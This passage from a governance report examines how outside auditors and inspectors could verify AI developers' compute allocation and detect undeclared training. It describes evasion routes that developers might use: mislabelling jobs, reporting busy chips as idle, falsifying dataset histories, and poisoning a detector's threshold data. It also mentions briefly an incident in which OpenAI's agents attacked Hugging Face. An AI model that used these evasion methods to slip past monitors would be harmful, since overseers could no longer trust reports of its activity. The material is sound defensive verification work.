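The most concrete design for such an account comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to slow AI development by moving chips from research on more capable models to customers and safety work, and they need a way for outsiders to confirm the move. Their process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its chip type, hours of use and time window, along with who ran it.
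2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

The rest of each log entry depends on the type of job. For research and development, the company records the code, the datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any other jobs and agents the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and the customer's or employee's access key. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed with the user not to. Programs that monitor other jobs get their own entries, with pointers to the jobs they monitor.

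Entries for inference also have a field headed "Feeds into training?". The answer is yes if the company trains on the output or on a paraphrase of it. The field applies to both customers' conversations and internal jobs, including the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning.

In Dean and Larsen's example, the company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on checking for misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% both served customers and fed into training. Dean and Larsen appear to count this 2% as capabilities work, since their headline figure for capabilities is 66%.

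### One entry, from the chip and from the log

Suppose an auditor opens the following entry, invented for illustration.

| Field | Log entry | What chip-level observation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Internal inference | Agrees: no backward pass or weight update |
| User | Access key of the mathematics data team | Nothing |
| Chips and time | 500 H100s for seven days, or 84,000 chip-hours | Agrees |
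| Model | M7, with 70 billion weights | Approximate size, from a kernel trace |
| Data | 210 billion tokens | A rough check on the amount |
| Feeds into training? | Yes | Nothing |
| Jobs launched | Filtering job for the project "maths-mix-4" | Nothing |

At the hardware level, this job looks like any other large inference job, but its project record reveals its purpose. The record has a separate entry for the filtering job, with code that keeps the one-third of M7's answers that a grading program marked correct and saves them as a dataset of 70 billion tokens. Nine days later, a training job lists maths-mix-4 among its datasets. The auditor can now assign the original 84,000 chip-hours to training-data generation.

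The auditor can also check whether the reported numbers are consistent. At 2 operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 2.9 × 10²² operations to process 210 billion tokens. That is about 10% of what 500 H100s could do in a week at top speed, which is believable for text generation. If the developer had reported only 2 billion tokens, the reported work would account for only about 0.1% of that capacity, and the auditor should ask what else the chips were used for.

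If someone on the data team had answered "no" in the training field, the activity on the chips would have looked the same. But the auditor could still find the error by starting with the training job and tracing where maths-mix-4 came from. To hide the link, the developer would also have to falsify the dataset's history. Comparing the dataset with saved transcripts would expose a crude falsification, but it would work less well if the developer had paraphrased the answers, and not at all if it had kept no transcripts.

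An honest answer can also become wrong if the company later trains on conversations it logged as ordinary customer service. The company would then need to correct old reports as well as publish new ones.

### Disputes over purpose

Dean and Larsen classify a job as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. They admit the definition is hard to make precise and has many edge cases. For example, a team might test whether a model can break into computers in order to make it safer, but the developer can also use the results to decide which skills to train next.

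If auditors interpret "capability work" broadly, a cap on it would also limit a good deal of safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) tries to avoid this kind of side effect by looking for ways to count compute that are hard to game but don't discourage developers from managing risks responsibly. But a generous exemption for safety work would give every team near the boundary a reason to describe its project as safety research.

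Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little so long as nobody can use "non-capabilities" compute for work that greatly advances capabilities. This is a sensible aim, but auditors would have to predict what research will lead to, which researchers themselves often get wrong.

Dean and Larsen expect that once a company's reputation depends on the published share, staff may pick favourable labels without intending to deceive. As a partial remedy, they propose publishing descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with bigger projects more likely to be drawn. If 5% of the compute in that category was actually used for capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 79% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. The sample also excludes compute used to serve customers,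 so it would not catch research disguised as a customer's job.

Converting chips to a common unit gives companies more room to choose how their compute use appears. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 new chips and serves customers with 100,000 old ones. If each new chip counts as 2.5 old ones because it does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast, research takes 56% of the compute. If it counts as 1.5 because its memory is 1.5 times as fast, research takes 43%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues criticise SB 27 because it would let each developer choose how to measure operations and which chips to use for research.

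These disputes explain why experts can disagree about how close developers' reports of compute use are to being verifiable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can check now or soon. This is believable for the amount, since people can count chips, but optimistic for allocation if the categories depend on what the computation is for. Cankaya also expects that verifying only totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough for an agreement between rival states.

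### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic process is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep up with rivals would have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even for such a company. They argue for this figure for a system that no company has built, and nobody has measured it in a trial audit. In the version on their blog, they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

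If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, how much it matters depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capability research at 15% of compute. A company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The slowdown would be weaker than planned, but much of it would remain, since the same company might have used 66% without a cap.

The same error would be far more serious under a ban on large training runs. For a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

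### Matching the log to other records

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's task into checking declared work and looking for undeclared work, much as Baker and colleagues divide a treaty inspector's. The job log helps with the first task but is nearly useless for the second, because a developer who runs a secret job is unlikely to log it. An auditor has to look for missing jobs in records that other people keep, or that the developer's staff would find hard to change afterwards.

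| Evidence | What the auditor compares | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices and a physical count | Available chip-hours and hours in the log | Chips at a site the auditor doesn't know about |
| Cloud bills | Rented hours and logged hours | Chips rented by a subsidiary or partner |
| Customers' invoices | Tokens sold and tokens logged as customer service | Use by customers who don't pay |
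| Code and datasets | What a job did and its stated purpose | Deleted or falsified files |
| Staff interviews | What people say a project was for and what the log says | Lies that staff have agreed on |

If a developer's invoices and sites both show 100,000 H100s, those chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. A log with 30.3 million chip-hours of jobs and 2.3 million idle chip-hours would leave 1 million, or 3%, unaccounted for. Broken machines and delayed log entries might explain the difference. But if the chips were secretly training a model at 40% utilisation during the missing hours, a gap of this size every two weeks would add up to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 14 weeks.

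A developer could instead report these hours as idle, so that the total still adds up. Power readings can help inspectors detect this. In this example, the company reports about 7,000 idle chips. An idle H100 draws about 70 watts, so together they should draw about half a megawatt, or less if some are switched off. If they were working near full power, they would draw almost 5 megawatts.

Matching the log with customers' payments makes it harder to pass off research as serving customers. If the log records that a customer used 50 billion tokens, there should normally be an invoice for them and a real business that can explain the purchase. This won't work for free chatbots. And if a customer forbids the developer to keep its text, the auditor would have a name, a model and a token count, but no transcripts to show whether the "customer" was doing the developer's own research.

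A company can also have its AI research done elsewhere. Lifland warns that it could use another developer's publicly available model for the research, which might appear in its accounts as a software subscription and not as compute. Or an outside firm could do research with the company's own models and hand back the results. An auditor who looks only at chips would miss the first case and might record the second as ordinary service to a customer. Contracts with other AI companies, and payments to them, would be better evidence. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies also state explicitly that they do not use outside compute in this way, so that a false report is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

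The auditor can check entries by having the declared code re-run on a sample of jobs. However, re-running the maths-mix-4 job would only confirm that M7 wrote the answers. To learn what the answers were for, the auditor has to read the later entries and the project's plans. The pointers between jobs should help, especially when an AI agent has launched hundreds of experiments that no employee remembers in detail. The auditor could also use them to ask why a project filed under safety keeps starting jobs that improve the company's main model.

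Interviews are most useful after the auditor has found a specific inconsistency. Staff can prepare an answer to "Do you use customer data for training?" more easily than they can prepare to be asked, separately from colleagues, who requested 70 billion tokens of solved mathematics problems and where the file went. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but are unsure how well either would work, because that depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A secret training run on tens of thousands of chips would probably involve engineers, data-centre technicians and finance staff, whereas a single researcher could mislabel a project without anyone's help.

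### Who checks, and who pays

An auditor checking a developer's compute report would need access to some of its most valuable secrets, including its code, research plans and customer list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for rigorous third-party audits that cover a developer's whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. That breadth matters for compute reports because a developer that chose which teams the auditor could see could keep the auditor away from those that used the compute hours missing from its report.

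Money can weaken an auditor's independence even when access is good. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens METR used in its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that pays for an inquiry could also limit how far it goes, though the payment doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual independent audits of large developers. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 summary.

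Penalties for false reports also affect how much care a company takes. Dean and Larsen would start by putting compute disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance with that framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size. Dean and Larsen would therefore move the figures into financial disclosures, or into a new law with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then order their own checks to avoid accidentally signing a false statement.

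SB 27's cap on research compute is due to start in April 2027, but independent verification of the compute reports would not begin until 18 months later, in October 2028. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit the reports itself in the meantime.

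## Interpreting alarms and combining the evidence

A detector's alarm doesn't show that an operator broke a rule. When most of the monitored work is permitted, most alarms may be false, even if the detector is very accurate. An inspector has to estimate how likely the alarm is to be right and look for evidence that could prove it wrong before demanding much of the operator.

### How often an alarm is right

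The reliability of an alarm depends on how common violations are as well as on how good the detector is. Rahman and Tajdari's chip-counter classifier caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose it checks 10,000 windows, of which 100 contain prohibited training and the rest contain no training at all:

- 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 true alarms;
- 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false alarms.

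Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about one in four, are correct. In the study, 97.39% of alarms were correct because a little over half of the test windows covered training.

| Share of windows with prohibited training | True alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

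The classifier also gives each window a probability of being training, which an inspector could easily misread. If that probability is calculated as if half of all windows were training, but the true share is 1%, a window scored at 90% has only about an 8% chance of being training.

An alarm that is right one time in four is still useful, because it raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 25%. Unless the operator uses a disguise that is new to the classifier, the absence of an alarm seems even more informative, since only about one of the other 9,598 windows contains training. Against the hardest disguise in the study, the classifier detected training 43% of the time, so 57 of the 100 training windows would raise no alarm.

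### Alarm volume across 10,000 chips

Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. If 10,000 chips each had the same rate, inspectors would receive about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or about one every three seconds.

That figure is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour for the cluster. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. For text generation, Kimpson's upper limit is 6.3 alarms an hour, which would mean up to 63,000 an hour across the cluster. The rate may also change from day to day, since the monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next.

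Inspectors can reduce false alarms by looking at many chips together. Suppose they apply a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.06% to 100 chips. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about three chips at a time, and the chance of it wrongly flagging 20 or more is less than one in a billion. A training run on all 100 chips would cause about 99 flags. If inspectors responded only when at least 20 chips were flagged, they would avoid almost every false alarm and still catch the run, though they would miss training on a handful of chips.

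The rule fails if all 100 chips run the same unusual but innocent job, because the classifier will probably make the same mistake on each. Inspectors should therefore group alarms by job and starting time, and open one investigation per job.

Repeated readings help in a similar way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested a rule that flags a building when its meter has triggered too many alarms by a fixed time for all of them to plausibly be false. The rule wrongly flagged a building twice in 2,000 simulated days. It caught fewer disguised runs than the method that multiplies scores together, and inspectors have to choose the observation time in advance. Both methods work less well if a building's false alarms share a cause that lasts for weeks.

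### An alarm in a cluster declared as inference

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares that all 10,000 H100s in its data centre serve customers with a 70-billion-weight model. Inspectors receive chip counter readings that the operator can't alter. They also have their own power meter in each hall, counters on the cables between machines, and a recording device on the cables that leave the building. The agreement uses the thresholds that Scher and colleagues propose, so training runs below 10²² operations need no approval and those above 10²⁴ are illegal.

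At 22:00 on a Monday, the classifier flags nearly all of the 2,000 chips in one hall. It also flags about 245 of the 8,000 chips elsewhere, scattered at random, which matches its normal error rate. At that rate, it would flag only about 61 chips in the first hall by mistake, so the job running there is probably causing the rest of the flags.

The inspectors can work out how long they have before a new training run reaches a given size. At 40% of top speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations an hour, so a new run would pass 10²² operations in three and a half hours and 10²⁴ in about two weeks. If the classifier had flagged the whole cluster, the run could reach 10²⁴ in less than three days.

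Three explanations fit the alarm, and each predicts different evidence.

| Source | Permitted fine-tuning | Faulty detector | Undeclared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Regular cycle for three hours | Possibly a regular cycle | Regular cycle for days |
| Traffic between machines | Repeated exchanges of gradients within the hall | Data flowing from this hall to the others | Repeated exchanges of gradients within the hall |
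| Chip-hours | 6,000, billed to one customer | Spread over the usual customers | 48,000 a day, billed to one company |
| Customer records | A hospital group with a fine-tuning contract | Thousands of ordinary accounts | A company with the same owner as the operator |
| Job log | Fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens | A new prompt-processing service | Customer inference |

### If the job was permitted fine-tuning

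The operator replies that a hospital group rented the hall from 22:00 to 01:00 to fine-tune the model, and that nobody updated the declaration. The power cycle did stop at 01:00.

The inspectors can't tell from the bill alone whether the run stayed below the threshold for approval. At 40% of top speed, 6,000 chip-hours give 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, just below the threshold, but at full speed they give 2.2 × 10²². Training this model on the 20 billion tokens recorded in the job log takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, which implies that the chips ran at a believable 39% of top speed. The inspectors then check the token count against the hospital's dataset and the price against the hospital's copy of the contract.

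They can now conclude that the alarm correctly detected training, that the rules allowed the training, and that the declaration was wrong. The operator has to correct the declaration. The inspectors should also watch for a repeat, because a second night of training on the same model would take the total above 10²². Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter states from committing a serious violation through many ambiguous ones, which could include a series of fine-tuning jobs that an operator claims it forgot to declare.

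### If the detector was wrong

The operator says that at 22:00 it moved all prompt processing into that hall and kept the other halls for generating the answers. The classifier had not been trained on any service split this way.

The power meter could mislead the inspectors here, because prompt processing can also produce a regular power cycle, which would seem to confirm the alarm. The network counters are more useful because machines that train together exchange gradients, whereas machines that process prompts send their KV caches to the halls that generate the answers and get little back. The inspectors find that nearly all the traffic flows out of the hall. They also have 300 of the hall's recorded jobs re-run, and all the results match the records.

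A direct test can settle most of the remaining doubt. The operator moves the service to another hall for ten minutes while inspectors watch. If the flags move with it, the service is causing them. If they stay, the inspectors should suspect the sensors or another job still running in the first hall.

The inspectors can then dismiss the alarm, but they have to retrain the classifier soon. Until they do, the operator knows of a hall where the inspectors expect false alarms and could train a model there without attracting attention.

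Detectors can also miss hidden training. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those used to define normal activity did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. In another test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold was enough to hide training that ran alongside inference. Checking the monitor with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it. Inspectors therefore need to test a detector with the kinds of disguised training they most want to catch.

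### If the training was undeclared

A dishonest operator would give the same explanation about prompt processing, or another equally ordinary-sounding one. Suppose it says that one large customer has rented the hall. The job log shows customer inference, the bills match the log, and the customer confirms the purchase.

The inspectors' own measurements don't match the job log. The network counters show 140 gigabytes moving around the hall every few seconds, the size of one set of gradients for the declared model. According to the job log, the cluster sends customers 500 billion tokens a day, 100 billion of them from this hall. At 200 bytes per token, 100 terabytes of text should leave the building each day, but the device on the outgoing cables records only 80. The missing 20 terabytes match the hall's supposed output. Ownership records then show that the customer and the operator belong to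 the same parent company.

The operator might reply that the customer keeps its answers in the building as synthetic data. That would explain the missing text but not the repeated exchanges within the hall. It would also contradict the log, which records the tokens as sent out to customers.

At this point the inspectors can justify concluding that the declaration is false, and training is by far the best explanation for their measurements. They still don't know what model the chips were training, whether the run will pass 10²⁴ operations, or whether the operator kept the results. To find out, they need access to the project's files or the people who worked on it.

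### Matching questions to sources

No single source was best for every question in the three versions of the case. For each question, the table lists the best source and a second one that could show the first to be wrong.

| Inspector's question | Best source | Second source that could contradict it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the chips busy? | Inspector's power meter | Chip counters | What they were doing |
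| How much did they compute? | Chip-hours | Energy use | Exact utilisation and number format |
| Were they training? | Inspector's current probes or power meter | Traffic between machines | Whether anyone kept the new weights |
| Which model ran? | Re-run of sampled jobs | Size of transfers between machines | Jobs missing from the records |
| Who ordered the job? | Customer and payment records | Company ownership records | Whether the customer was acting for someone else |
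| What was it for? | Job log and project files | Separate interviews with staff | What people will do with the results later |

The second source is often less precise than the first, but it can still expose a false claim.

### When two sources are independent

Two sources are independent if a mistake or lie in one doesn't make the same mistake or lie more likely in the other. Independence can make confirmed alarms much more reliable. Suppose a power meter checks each of the 99 true and 303 false alarms from the earlier example. In simulations, the tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the meter performs this well and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, it will confirm about 95 of the true alarms and 3 of the false ones, so 97% of confirmed alarms will be correct. But if the meter also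 flags half of the innocent jobs that the classifier flagged, it will confirm about 152 false alarms, and only 39% of confirmed alarms will be correct.

The prompt-processing hall shows how this can happen even when inspectors own the equipment. Chip counters and power meters both respond to heavy, regular work, so the same innocent job can cause false alarms in both. A current probe would add little, since it measures the same electricity as the power meters. Traffic counters would add more because they respond to where data goes.

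One operator may also control several sources. If it falsifies its job log, it can falsify its bills to match, and it may control the program that reports the chips' counters. Agreement among the three records is then little better evidence than one record alone. Inspectors should ask who could have altered all the records they are comparing. A contract with a customer that has the same parent company as the operator doesn't count as outside evidence.

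Rahman and Tajdari provide a small example of what a second source can add. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the chip's power reading with that of a smart plug that measured the whole machine. The machine drew 68–80 watts more than the chip reported during ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180–230 watts more during four kinds of disguised training. The gap grew because the disguises kept the host processor busy, which the chip's counters could not show.

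Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification. Three involve hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human sources help because a technician's account is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a meter reading. The people likely to know about undeclared work in a known data centre include the researchers involved, the officials who ordered it, anyone who helped to fool the instruments, and the staff who manage the cluster. However, an operator can pressure all of them to tell the same story.

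### From a request for explanation to an on-site inspection

Inspectors should check their own equipment before they contact the operator. After that, Baker and colleagues set out responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. Applied to the flagged hall, with an inspection added, the order would be:

1. **Request an explanation.** An alarm that lasts, or that covers many chips at once, is enough to justify this. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts to settle such questions. The fine-tuning case could end here, once the operator had supplied the contract and the token count.
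2. **Monitor the hall more closely with the methods already in use.** This is justified if the explanation is vague or the alarm continues. Inspectors could have 3,000 of the hall's jobs re-run instead of 300. They would learn no new secrets, but both sides would bear the cost, which gives an honest operator a reason to keep its declarations accurate.
3. **Let people examine records and question staff.** Inspectors need a specific contradiction to justify this step, such as the missing 20 terabytes. The operator's own employees could look at the code and plans first, and inspectors would read them directly only if doubts remained.
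4. **Inspect the site.** This is justified if the operator can't explain why the inspectors' own instruments contradict its declaration, if someone seems to have tampered with those instruments, or if the operator refuses an earlier step. An agreement can make refusal a violation in itself, so that an operator gains nothing by staying silent.

A precautionary shutdown doesn't have a fixed place in this order. Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because it could be very expensive. The main reason to use it early would be lack of time. If 2,000 chips are under suspicion, the inspectors have about two weeks before a new run could reach 10²⁴ operations, which is long enough to try the milder steps. They might not have that long if all 10,000 are under suspicion, and might have to ask for a shutdown while the operator is still preparing its answer.

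On-site inspections have long been politically difficult, and Soviet objections to them held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, would limit them to the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. If the operator had tampered with readings from 2,000 of its 10,000 chips, a random check of 20 would find at least one about 99% of the time. If it had tampered with only 100, the same check would succeed about 18% of the time.

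*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes inspections as usable today, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras would partly fill the gaps between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips, so that the footage shows whether anyone has added, removed or modified hardware.

In the flagged hall, inspectors would compare the footage with the number of chips, check the seals on their sensors, and trace the cables to see which machines were connected. They would also search the storage for saved copies of the weights, the best evidence of what the chips had been training. When inspectors first ask the operator for an explanation, they should also ask it to preserve the hall's files, because it could delete those copies within hours.
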